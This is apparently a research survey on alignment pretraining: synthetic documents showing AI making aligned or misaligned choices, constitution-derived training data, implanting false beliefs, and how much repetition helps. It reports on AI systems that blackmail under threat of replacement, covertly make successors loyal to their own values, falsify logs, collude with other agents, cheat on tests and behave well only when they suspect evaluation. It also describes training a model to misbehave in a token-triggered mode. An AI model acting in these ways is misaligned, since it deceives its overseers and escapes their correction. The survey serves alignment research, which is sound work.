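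## Stories about AI behaviour at one per cent of pretraining

Unlike the rephrasing experiments, Tice and colleagues' experiments measured which actions models choose. The team generated new documents to make up 1% of the training data.

Tice and colleagues started from the premise that web text about AI is full of systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. A language model learns from its training text how different kinds of characters tend to behave, so a model told in a prompt that it is an AI may act like the AI systems in that text. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that a system acts against the intentions of its developers. If they are right, training on many stories about well-behaved AI should have the opposite effect.

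### From 2,671 scenarios to 15 million documents

The team collected 136 texts on AI risk, mostly blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 used them to write 2,671 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, with the misaligned one written to look useful. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals in the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the specification.

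Other language models then wrote documents about each situation. Their prompt contained the question, the action the AI took, the action it rejected, some topics and a type of document, such as a research paper, a news report or the plot of a film. The models had to explain both the choice and the rejection without copying the wording of the options. The AI took the aligned action in half of the documents and the misaligned action in the other half. This produced 14,944,632 documents with about 11 billion tokens in total, or roughly 2,800 documents per question for each of the two actions.

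The documents varied in type, in which of six generators wrote them, and, for some generators, in how much the generator reasoned before writing. If the six document types listed in the paper are the only ones, an even spread would give about 78 aligned documents for each combination of scenario, type and generator.

Generating a billion tokens with two commercial models cost about $500. At that price, the 5.5 billion synthetic tokens used in training one model would cost under $3,000, compared with about $35,000 for training the model.

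The corpus probably had a repetition count of 1, measured by wording. The aligned half held about 5.5 billion tokens, and the model trained on 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. These totals are consistent with a single pass using different documents in each stage, but the team could have used some documents twice and left others out.

Each scenario was repeated heavily, appearing with the same choice and outcome about 2,500 times during pretraining, or once every 200 million tokens. Extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' experiments suggests that a model of this size could learn a fact that appeared only once every several billion tokens. Many of the documents must also be semantic duplicates. Even if documents about the same scenario had a gradient similarity of only 0.1, by Kazdan and colleagues' formula 7.5 million documents would provide no more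 independent training signal than about 27,000 unrelated ones.

### What changed in the models' choices

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format. They tested each model with four versions of the prompt and the two answer options in both orders.

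Without synthetic documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. With aligned documents making up 1% of both stages, the rate was 9%. The documents were based on the same questions used in this test, so the model had trained on thousands of accounts of an AI choosing well in each situation. For a fairer test, the team had Claude write another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety and generated no documents for them. On these, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

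So the model had learned more than the outcome of each scenario, but the textbook questions are only weak evidence of a general disposition. A single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. In many of the published examples, the misaligned option ends with a justification starting with "since", while the aligned option includes a drawback introduced by "even though". A model could do well on both sets by learning that an AI in such a situation defers to its overseers and accepts the drawback.

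The right answers are also obvious to a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose fewer than 1% of the misaligned options when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of them when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

The same share of misaligned documents had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions with matching documents and left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

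The team also trained a model on data after using a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI. This model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the first set of questions and 22% on the textbook set. Adding good examples therefore helped much more than filtering did.

For the filtered run, the team removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and filled the gap by repeating random documents from the rest, so the 500 billion training tokens included 453.5 billion unique ones. Documents appeared 1.10 times on average, and about one in ten appeared more than once. That is far below four passes, so this confound is negligible. The breadth of the filter matters more, because it also removed technical writing about machine learning and left the model with less information about AI of any kind.

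In another comparison, the scenario documents did far better on the test questions than longer fiction used in their place in midtraining. One mixture contained 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified by a newly invented token.

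Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction uses too many tokens on plot and scenery, and that good conduct in everyday stories may not carry over to high-stakes decisions. But the scenario documents had an advantage because the team generated them from the test questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of text would improve a model's behaviour more in ordinary use.

### When to add the documents

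The team put its models through post-training with 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers that taught the models to prefer the better one. To study timing, it also added the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of continued training at the end. Half of that extra text was synthetic and half came from the midtraining data. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents:

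| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of the stage | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned documents, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
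| Continued training only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In base models, which have not yet been post-trained, inserting documents later in training had the stronger effect in both directions. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout did best, and continued training did almost as well.

Tice and colleagues conclude that inserting documents late captures most of the benefit of using them throughout. This is clearly true of continued training, which kept about nine tenths of that benefit after post-training. Midtraining alone kept only half, but about four fifths when the researchers added an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

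These runs are a poor test of timing alone. Training on documents throughout used eleven times as much synthetic text as either late method, and documents made up half of the data in the continued-training stage. The lasting benefit of the longest exposure could therefore come from starting early or from using more text.

The base models seem to have needed less synthetic text than they got. Misalignment rates usually came close to their final values early in midtraining. The team tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens, and each interval included only about 84 million synthetic tokens.

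After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made misaligned choices less often (26.9%) than the model trained without any synthetic documents (34.9%). Its rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents was unchanged. The researchers have no clear explanation for this odd result, but they suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

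The improvement also looks large partly because the baseline did poorly. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after its own post-training. The team copied much of that post-training, but OLMo-3 7B's training was fuller and included reinforcement learning, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It still shows that a model can reach about the same score without this kind of alignment pretraining.

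The effect of the aligned documents lasted through another 728 million tokens of harmless training on multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' misalignment rates stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training.

However, when the team fine-tuned its models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations for extreme sports, all of them, including the one pretrained with aligned documents, began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. No kind of pretraining consistently prevented this. A small amount of opposing data had a similar effect in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment.

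General ability fell slightly. The average on seven benchmarks was 49% without synthetic documents, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with either kind of late insertion. Most of the four-point drop came from ARC Easy, which fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA, which fell from 66% to 55%. When the team added aligned documents throughout the filtered data, neither score fell, but a mathematics score dropped from 35% to 24%. The team trained each model only once, so these changes look more like variation between runs than a reliable effect of the documents.

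### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test with a stronger model and a training process closer to that of a commercial product. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents and another on 230,000 misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens in each case, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this step.

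The documents came from a midtraining subset of the dataset that Tice and colleagues released. They averaged about 1,480 tokens, twice the average for the full dataset. This suggests that they were a separate batch, and makes it less likely that the original models had trained on them in pretraining. If the subset covers all the scenarios, it has about 86 documents for each.

All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which combined learning from examples with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models were about equally capable.

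On the original multiple-choice questions, the model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose aligned actions far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

OpenAI then ran seven tests of written answers, including compliance with the company's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which a model facing replacement could blackmail someone. On five of them, training on aligned documents and training on misaligned documents gave similar results. Training on the aligned documents gave better results in the blackmail scenario, while training on the misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being in difficult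 situations.

On all of these tests, both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that documents about AI alignment may help by drawing attention to the subject, whatever the AI in the story does. The prompt used to generate the documents supports this idea. It called for an explanation of the rejected action as well as the chosen one, so a misaligned document also describes what an aligned AI would have done.

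The comparison model trained on no extra text. A better control would have trained on the same number of neutral documents, perhaps about AI systems doing routine work. Without that control, the experiment can't separate the effect of attention to alignment from that of training on more documents of this general kind.

In the last set of tests, the models had to act, either completing tasks in which they could secretly break rules or trying to solve coding problems that were impossible without cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of whether it would falsify logs or collude with other AI agents, but worst on one that involved verifying a long document. The three models' average scores across all these tests did not differ significantly.

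### Why the effect did not carry over

The two studies are consistent. Both found an effect on questions resembling the documents. Tice and colleagues could not realistically test how their models act because the models were too weak, so OpenAI tested a claim that the original experiments had left open.

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. In the original study, 500 million tokens, less than 50% more, were enough to cut misaligned choices after post-training from 34.9% to 15.2%. More documents about the same scenarios would probably add little, because at a gradient similarity of 0.1, 86 documents per scenario already provide about nine tenths of the independent signal that 2,800 would. A larger amount could still help the effect survive later training. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of its model or the length of its pretraining, so the documents may have been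 a much smaller dose than they were for the smaller models.

The narrow content is a better explanation. Nearly all of the documents describe an AI choosing between two options, with a clear lesson. A model that learns from them how to answer questions with the same structure may not apply the lesson when it is fixing code and finds a way to cheat, since nothing in the prompt presents that choice as a test of character.

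The original study's results also suggest that the effect was narrow. In base models, the aligned documents lowered scores on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had little effect on a test of five broader personality traits. Post-training removed most of the differences. Stories that used other kinds of situations hardly improved performance on the scenario questions, which suggests that transfer was also weak in the opposite direction. These results are not conclusive, because neither team gave its model a broader set of documents and then tested it on realistic tasks.

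The training stage seems less important. OpenAI trained on the documents alone after pretraining, much like the continued training that had worked well for the smaller models. It did not test adding them earlier, but suggests that documents introduced during pretraining might have a more lasting effect. Tice and colleagues' comparison of stages offers some support, since the model trained with documents throughout did best after post-training, but that model was also trained on far more synthetic text.

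Later training probably explains part of the difference. The original post-training used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI used a lot of it. On every test of written answers except the blackmail scenario, scores improved during reinforcement learning, and by more than they differed between sets of documents. The harm from misaligned documents also tended to fade, even on questions close to the scenarios. But the multiple-choice results kept their expected order, so reinforcement learning did not simply erase what the documents taught.

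The researchers who created the documents are now working on this problem. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, says its mission is to give models a well-aligned starting point whose effects last through reinforcement learning.

Young describes a later project from the organisation in which researchers midtrained Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. The team reports that the model learned to generalise misalignment selectively. This is evidence that documents about AI can shape a large model's behaviour, but the project tested a different method, so it does not replicate either study.

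Documents about AI systems facing tests of character could also complicate measurement by making a model better at recognising such tests, so it might behave well only when it suspects one. OpenAI lists this as a question for future experiments. The problem would affect the multiple-choice results most, because those questions closely resemble the documents.

### Separating new documents from repeated ones

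Neither study varied the number of unique documents separately from the number of passes. When Tice and colleagues compared documents throughout training with documents in midtraining only, the number of documents per scenario, the total amount of text and its timing all changed. Their results show that a model can learn from thousands of differently worded documents about the same scenario, but not that the different wording was necessary.

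Continued training would be a cheap way to find out. At the speed of the original runs, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 40 GPU-hours, not counting post-training. The experiment could keep the total at 500 million synthetic tokens and cover all 2,671 scenarios in each of three runs:

| Unique synthetic tokens | Passes | Approximate documents per scenario |
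|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 | 130 to 250 |
| 50 million | 10 | 13 to 25 |
| 5 million | 100 | 1 to 3 |

A fourth run could use every available document on each of about 270 scenarios, which would also fill 500 million tokens in one pass. The released documents are enough for all four runs.

If the model with 5 million unique tokens did as well on the textbook questions as the one with 500 million, most of the generated wording would have been unnecessary. If the fourth model did worse than the first, new situations would matter more than extra documents about the old ones. The researchers would also need to test written answers and actions in a model capable of both, since multiple-choice scores did not predict those results in OpenAI's experiment.

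## Expanding a constitution or specification into training documents

Some developers have a single authoritative document on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison gives the length of Anthropic's document as just over 35,000 tokens. One per cent of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage is 500 million tokens, so filling that share with the constitution alone would take about 14,300 passes. The same share of a 500-billion-token pretraining run would take about 143,000. With a text this small, as in Chudnovsky and colleagues' most extreme runs, nearly all of those passes would only waste computation.

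Models can learn a text of this length. Willison describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. But repeating a text often enough for a model to recite it fills very little of a 1% share of the training data, so the rest has to come from new documents.

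### From one text to thousands of documents

Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic writes training documents from its constitution. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. For each subtype, Claude drafts several documents together, which makes them more likely to differ, with the whole constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it. The team then scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and keeps only those that score well.

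Much of the prompting is meant to prevent invented facts. Drafts must not name experts, give dates or make detailed claims about the outside world. They may quote the constitution where a real document would, as in a blog post about it, but a science fiction story should not mention it. The team wanted some documents to be neutral about the constitution or even critical of it, but allowed none that showed Claude violating it, because the model might learn that Claude behaves that way.

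The full corpus mixes several kinds of document and came to over 300 million tokens, more than 8,000 times the length of the constitution. Fewer than two passes through it would fill 1% of the 50-billion-token stage.

Each draft in this pipeline uses whatever part of the constitution suits the document, and the pipeline never breaks the constitution into separate claims. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report from June 2026, describes the opposite approach. The team began with a short bulleted list of good traits they wanted to give Gemini 3 Flash. Before writing each document, the generator chose which trait to show, what Gemini would do because of it, and how a reader would learn why the action showed that trait. Another model then criticised the draft and rewrote it, ideally from scratch.

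The method builds on model spec midtraining, in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents about a specification before teaching them to chat. They found that the documents could shape what the models learned from later chat examples. Explaining the reasons for a behaviour also helped the behaviour generalise.

Splitting a text into claims makes sure every claim gets covered, but can lose the relations between them. Google DeepMind's best source document also explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to apply them. The researchers suspect that a bare list forces traits into situations where they don't belong. If nearly every document has the form "in situation X, Gemini did Y", a model can lower its loss by learning to do Y all the time. They did not test this explanation separately.

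### What Anthropic's documents changed

Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on the documents, then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. Without the documents, the model chose blackmail more than 60% of the time in their test. The rate was 25% with the 300-million-token corpus and 19% with a corpus weighted more toward stories about admirable AI. It was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size they tried. The constitution doesn't mention this scenario, so the improvement was a form of transfer.

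The team tried plain descriptions of Claude, or of AI systems in general, following the constitution, as well as documents claiming that an AI that follows one part also follows the others. The best results came from documents that imitated ordinary web text and from open-ended discussions, such as a student's report on a national constitution. The researchers think that discussion lets a model explore the details, and that the variety of formats also helps.

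The team also converted each set of documents into chats, in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant answered with the document's content. On questions about what the constitution says, every set worked better as documents than as chats. On open-ended questions about values, the difference was small. The team conjectures that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chat data may teach it that the assistant makes things up on the subject. Whatever the cause, the result gives developers a reason to turn a specification into documents.

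The best evidence on revision comes from a different dataset, 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas. In the last step of making the chats, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Models trained on the finished chats misbehaved about 1% of the time on three tests that offered them a tempting but unethical option. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Leaving out an earlier rewrite of the users' questions raised it only to 2%. Nobody has published the same comparison for documents, though Google DeepMind likewise advises developers on a tight budget to save their best model for criticism and rewriting.

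The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues used training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning included no safety training, so it did not reinforce the documents' effect in this way. Anthropic's result therefore leaves open whether the documents' influence would survive a long stretch of training unrelated to the constitution.

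The model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that it had partly learned about a character instead of taking on the character's values. Adding good chat examples did not close this gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tests of belief

A constitution describes the model trained on it, and the developer wants the model to act as if that description were true. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem by using synthetic document fine-tuning to implant false facts. They train a model on many generated documents, all written as if a certain claim were true.

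Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model, usually one claim at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model then generated document types and ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. The team fine-tuned the chat model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

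They tested three signs of belief:

- **Use.** The model wrote software for a smart oven, answered questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks stated the claim.
- **Resistance.** The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
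- **Internal representation.** A classifier trained to separate true from false statements, using the model's internal activations, judged the implanted claims.

The model used plausible false claims in its work, defended them in debate and represented them much as it represented true statements. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference. When the researchers instead put the claim in the model's prompt, the model also used it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure.

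Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter classifier could also tell implanted claims from true ones, except for the most plausible claims, which were about recent events.

A model can therefore pass one test of belief and fail another, which matters when a developer wants to know whether the model has adopted a principle. Most statements in a constitution are easier to believe than a new law of gravity, though some may conflict with the many stories in which AI systems deceive people. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they implanted isolated facts, and that values or connected systems of belief may behave differently.

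Implanting one belief in a model can disturb others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model updated related beliefs to fit a new one, as intended, but also changed unrelated beliefs. An 8-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs mostly alone but updated related ones less consistently. Both errors would matter for a constitution, because its principles limit each other.

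### Varied documents or the same ones again

Slocum and colleagues compared their varied documents with paraphrases of the description they had started from, and concluded that variety was a key reason the beliefs generalised. This agrees with the general pretraining experiments, in which models learned more from new kinds of document than from new wording.

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* includes the closest thing to a direct test of repetition. A team at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared one, three, five and seven passes over the documents with a fixed training budget of about 20.5 million tokens. More passes therefore meant fewer distinct documents, with about 9,600 for one pass, 3,200 for three and 1,400 for seven.

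In several of their experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, but they report no scores to show how large the advantage was. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, on post-trained chat models, to make the models believe particular facts. Still, this result counts against the idea that a new document always helps more than another pass over an old one. All the documents conveyed the same facts, and 3,200 of them may already have contained most of the useful variety. The finding is compatible with the conclusion of Slocum and colleagues, who compared varied documents with paraphrases, not with a smaller set of equally varied documents.

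A bigger problem than repetition for the Apollo researchers was that their models could answer direct questions about the new facts but often didn't use them while working on a task. Making the documents more specific to the task helped. For example, a general article saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model rewriting a web service, while an article about regulators' requirements for that kind of rewrite might.

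They also removed a tag that Slocum and colleagues had put at the start of every synthetic document. The tag was meant to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations, since the model learned to predict the fact only after the tag. A marker like the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments could therefore make a model less likely to apply a constitution's principles in ordinary conversations.

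These studies differ in what they trained and who ran them, and none of them added its documents during the main pretraining run:

| Work | Text or claim behind the documents | Point in training | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Base model, before chat training | The developer, on its own models |
| Google DeepMind | A document of desired traits | Mostly before chat training | The developer, on its own model |
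| Baines and colleagues | A fictional charter | Base model, before chat training | Outside researchers, on open models |
| Slocum and colleagues | Single false facts | Fine-tuning of a chat model | Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, on open models |
| *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* | Chosen facts | Fine-tuning of a chat model | Outside researchers, mainly on open models |

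The results most favourable to expanding a constitution come from developers' own reports, and outsiders cannot rerun those experiments on the same models.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A specification is most valuable where later training gives the model no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with their seven-clause charter for dispatching trading ships. One clause, for example, gives a run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. The 190 million tokens of midtraining documents included all seven clauses. The fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but demonstrated only five of the clauses.

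The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the midtraining documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The documents helped, but not enough to make either model reliable.

Many of those documents showed an AI dispatcher applying the two clauses. When the team replaced them with the same amount of text that only described dispatchers as following the clauses, the improvement shrank in both models. This suggests that part of the improvement came from the worked examples. The result is the most relevant one for a developer considering repeating a constitution word for word, because a constitution mostly describes conduct. But the replacement text was varied, so the experiment does not show how exact repetition would compare.

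A second setting gave a worse result. The researchers invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about all eight rules, then fine-tuned them on examples of four. At every size tested, the models followed the other four less often after fine-tuning than before, so demonstrating part of a specification can apparently weaken a model's adherence to the rest.

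Training on more documents did not stop conflicting fine-tuning examples from undermining the charter. Across models with 12 billion to 110 billion parameters, changing which motive the fine-tuning examples favoured had a larger effect than even big changes in the amount of midtraining.

These findings look much less encouraging than Anthropic's, and the content of the documents may explain part of the difference. Baines and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that nothing learned in pretraining would help. A model can't infer from general decency that a tie between crews goes to the one that has waited longest. But it has already learned a great deal about blackmail, and may only need to learn from the documents that Claude is a character who refuses. If so, a constitution's broad values should transfer better than its specific or surprising rules. No experiment has compared how well the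 two transfer within one specification.

Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the broad traits the team wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat seems to have helped. Midtraining eventually improved results on most of the safety tests, while chat fine-tuning on examples of the traits improved results on all of them. According to Baines and colleagues, a 2026 study of constitutional midtraining by Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern, with gains in several settings but weaker gains when the model had to resist pressure.

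### The case for keeping exact copies

Only an exact copy of a specification is certain to contain what its authors approved. The meaning often depends on qualifiers, and a generator that writes thousands of documents could easily turn "normally defer to the operator" into "always defer to the operator". The two phrases would probably score as nearly identical on a measure of semantic similarity. Having the exact text also lets a developer, or anyone else, test whether the model recalls the published sentence or a looser version.

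Whoever expands a constitution also has to settle questions the text leaves open. Kutasov and colleagues told the reviewing model that the constitution leaves room for ambiguous situations and that refusing to take part is often the worse choice. This is probably the intended reading, but it is still an interpretation, and it guides the revision of every document. Claude both writes and reviews the drafts, so a misreading shared by both instances is likely to go uncorrected.

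Generators also introduce their own recurring names and plots. The Apollo team found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic documents. Anthropic's drafting prompt bans both "Sarah" and "Chen", which suggests that its researchers had seen the same name recur. A recurring plot can do more harm than a recurring name. Many of Google DeepMind's early documents featured someone who criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right, and the team thinks this made the lesson less clear.

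In its chat data, examples that were each reasonable on their own taught the model to ask for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" The researchers then built a tool to find such patterns. A language model looks for recurring features in batches of examples, and the tool merges those that turn up repeatedly and counts them across the dataset. Removing examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise reduced the share of the model's answers that did so from 52% to 41%. The model's score on the safety test they were studying barely changed, so the test alone would not have revealed the habit.

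Exact repetition avoids all of these problems and uses few tokens. A hundred passes over 35,000 tokens come to 3.5 million tokens, or 0.007% of a 50-billion-token stage. A developer could therefore repeat the canonical text a hundred times and still fill almost all of the 1% share with other documents.

The copies would probably do little to improve the model's behavior, because a model that learns from one fixed text, as in the biography experiments, may be able to recite it but not use it. Baines and colleagues also point to evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, which could be a problem for a text with many prohibitions. A rewritten document can express the same rule by describing what the model does, and can explain the reason for the rule.

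Generated documents can quote the constitution directly, repeating its exact wording in contexts that explain it. If 1% of Anthropic's 300 million tokens were direct quotes, the corpus would contain as much of the constitution's wording as 86 full copies. But the generator chooses what to quote, and it will probably quote memorable lines more often than qualifiers. Counting how often each sentence of the constitution appears in the corpus would show which ones are rarely quoted.

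## A worked plan for a 50-million-token alignment corpus

Suppose a developer has 50 million tokens of alignment text and plans to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, with alignment text making up 1% of each stage. Tice and colleagues trained models of almost this size on the same token budgets, so their costs and behavioural results are a good reference. All figures for this design are calculations, and most of them extrapolate from much smaller models.

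One per cent of pretraining is 5 billion tokens, and one per cent of midtraining is 500 million. The identity r = hD/U gives the unique text needed to fill each:

| Passes | Unique tokens for pretraining | Expansion of the corpus | Unique tokens for midtraining | Expansion of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 100 times | 500 million | 10 times |
| 4 to 5 | 1 to 1.25 billion | 20 to 25 times | 100 to 125 million | 2 to 2.5 times |
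| 10 | 500 million | 10 times | 50 million | none |
| 15 to 20 | 250 to 333 million | 5 to 7 times | 25 to 33 million | none |
| 100 | 50 million | none | 5 million | none |

At 20 passes, the original corpus could fill 2% of midtraining.

### How far to expand

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens to generate text. At that price, expanding the corpus five to seven times would cost $100 to $140, and expanding it a hundred times would cost about $2,500. Checking and revising every draft would cost several times more, but still little compared with training.

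A better reason to stop early is that each new version adds less than the one before. By Kazdan and colleagues' formula, if versions of a document have a gradient similarity of 0.5, six of them provide as much independent training signal as 1.5 unrelated documents, and a hundred provide as much as 2. At a similarity of 0.1, six versions provide as much as 3.8 unrelated documents, and a hundred as much as 9.1. So going well beyond six versions is worthwhile only if the generator adds new situations or arguments.

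### Where a hundred passes stands

A hundred passes is far more than worked best in the mixture experiments. Sedova and colleagues found that 15 to 20 passes worked best for German and up to 35 for a small set of Wikipedia articles, and Jeha and colleagues' best Arabic mixture used nearly 50. Zhou and colleagues could not have found a best count above 32, because even a run trained only on Wikipedia text would have repeated it just 32 times. The limit in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* was seven passes.

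Some runs went beyond a hundred passes. In one, Sedova and colleagues made about 115 passes over their smallest quality-filtered set and got a much higher loss than with broader sets. For a small alignment corpus, a hundred passes is at least twice the highest number reported as best, and the closest direct evidence is unfavourable.

Even 15 to 20 passes would extrapolate from the German experiments. Their largest model had 539 million parameters, or about 11 for each unique German token. A 7-billion-parameter model with 250 to 333 million unique alignment tokens would have 21 to 28 parameters per unique token. Matching the German ratio would take about 650 million unique tokens, which would fill the 1% share in about eight passes. A cautious developer could choose eight passes as a middle course.

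### Four options

| Option | Passes | New text needed | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the corpus at 1% of pretraining | 100 | None | The model memorises the wording but does not apply the ideas | Weak: far above the best counts for loss |
| Lower the share to 0.15% to 0.2% of pretraining | 15 to 20 | None | The model sees too little alignment text | Moderate for loss, in small models; very weak for behaviour |
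| Expand the corpus, then repeat it at 1% of pretraining | 15 to 20 | 200 to 283 million tokens | New versions add little or distort the message | Moderate for loss; indirect for behaviour |
| Use the corpus only in midtraining, at 1% | 10 | None | The effect fades during post-training | Moderate for loss; some for behaviour, but with unrepeated text |

Harm to general ability does not clearly favour any of these options. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that general loss rises by about 0.002 bits per byte for a hundred passes and 0.0004 for twenty. The larger rise is close to the differences they treat as noise. However, if the peak in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* is extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the most harmful number of passes is about 8 or 15, depending on whether the parameter count includes the embedding tables. Cutting a hundred passes to twenty might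 therefore bring the model closer to the worst count for general text. At a share of 1% the harm would probably be small in either case, but a developer should measure it.

The options differ more in how often each idea appears during training. With a hundred passes over 500 billion tokens, each document appears once every 5 billion tokens, compared with once every 25 billion at a share of 0.2%. Scaling up Gu and colleagues' results suggests that a model of this size stops learning a fact that appears less than once every 8 to 22 billion tokens. By that estimate, the model might not learn a point made in only one document at the lower share. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* cites the same threshold as a reason not to reduce a valuable source's share as training runs grow.

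Expansion avoids this problem. If each document has five versions and the model trains on each version 20 times, each exact text appears only once every 25 billion tokens, but its content appears every 5 billion, as often as with a hundred exact passes. This only works if every version keeps the point that matters, so checking the versions is worth the effort.

Midtraining is the stage that the loss experiments match most closely. The largest German model did best at a share of 1.9%, with the same corpus size and almost the same run length as this midtraining stage. But that model was trained from scratch, while this one would already have trained on 500 billion tokens.

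The German runs also kept the learning rate constant, but midtraining often ends with a long decay. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, a long decay lowered the tolerance for repetition, so ten passes may be closer to the limit than the German results suggest.

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence on how midtraining affects behaviour. They conclude that adding documents only during midtraining captures most of the benefit of using them throughout, although more of the effect faded in post-training. Their midtraining-only models trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, probably without repetition. Ten passes over 50 million tokens would provide the same amount of training text, but only a tenth as much of it would be distinct, so the effect might be smaller.

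Midtraining is a reasonable first step. It needs no new text, and at the speed of Tice and colleagues' runs it would take about 1,800 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 18,000 for pretraining. If the effect is too weak after post-training, the next step could be to expand the corpus five to seven times and include it in pretraining as well. If both stages used the same documents, 20 passes in pretraining would become 22 in total.

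### An experiment to separate share, repetition and variety

The choice between repeating and expanding depends on whether new wording, new situations or simply more alignment text changes behaviour. A developer could find out by midtraining several copies of one pretrained model. Six of the runs would use exact copies of documents from the original corpus, with two shares and three amounts of unique text. The table gives the number of passes in each run:

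| Share of 50 billion tokens | 5 million unique tokens | 25 million unique tokens | 50 million unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 10 |

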